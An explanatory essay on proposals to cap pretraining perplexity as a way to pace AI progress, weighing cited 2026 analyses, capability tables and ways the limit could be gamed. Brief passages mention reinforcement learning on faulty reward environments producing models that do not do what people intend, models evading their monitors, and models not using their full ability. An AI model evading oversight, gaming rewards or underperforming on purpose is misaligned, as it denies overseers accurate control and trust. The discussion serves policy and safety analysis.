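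OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

#### Better models with the same loss

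Kaplan's main objection, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that the loss does not depend on what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which pair OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the benchmark index.

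| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but the score rises by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller rise, from 130 to 140, again with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

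OpenAI's own loss curve supports Yudkowsky. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from later training and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

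We can see why this happens by using a pretrained model as the baseline. If a developer draws a thousand responses and keeps the best, that response scores 10.8 bits of optimisation power on average, but the pretraining loss hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning makes a similar shift towards high-scoring responses permanent, and perplexity doesn't measure this kind of steering.

But the same picture explains why Pachocki values perplexity. A better predictor starts closer to the target, so it needs less selection to reach it. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has a one in a million chance of appearing in a model's response. Finding it then takes about 20 bits of selection. If better pretraining raises the chance to one in a thousand, it takes about 10 bits.

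In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much each contributes by comparing reasoning models with downloadable weights over time, holding their perplexity fixed. Their benchmark scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true at the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more work into everything else.

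#### How a company could get round the limit

A limit on perplexity also gives companies a reason to raise a model's measured perplexity without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. This trick would be easy to spot, but there are probably subtler ones, and some honest changes in training method would look much the same.

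Comparing companies is difficult even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one splits it into 30% more tokens. If the model that uses fewer tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, the other has 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference. The sample of text matters too. OpenAI admits that its own is small, and Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could easily assemble a shared set.

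Kaplan also worries that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. His evidence, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and flaws in some of them seem to have contributed to recent incidents. A limit on prediction would thus push companies towards the stage of training that teaches a model to steer, using rewards that may be faulty proxies.

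This is the most serious of his objections, because the others mean only that the limit would be incomplete. Larsen and colleagues accept most of his objections but still favour the proposal. They suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI that does research better than any human. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could advance very quickly if the limit ended. But they expect a slower start to be worthwhile, and think that an agreed limit could be improved over time. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and his own list of difficulties includes progress outside pretraining.

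Kaplan wants companies to share their models' losses and also to track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability after training is closer to steering than perplexity is, since benchmarks usually require a model to bring about a result, though the tester chooses it. The speed-up of AI research belongs in Bostrom's equation. Only the evasion measure tests whether a model can steer against people trying to stop it, which is the main subject of arguments about danger. But a model may fail that test either because it can't evade its monitors or because it didn't try, and Everitt and colleagues found that models often don't use their full ability.
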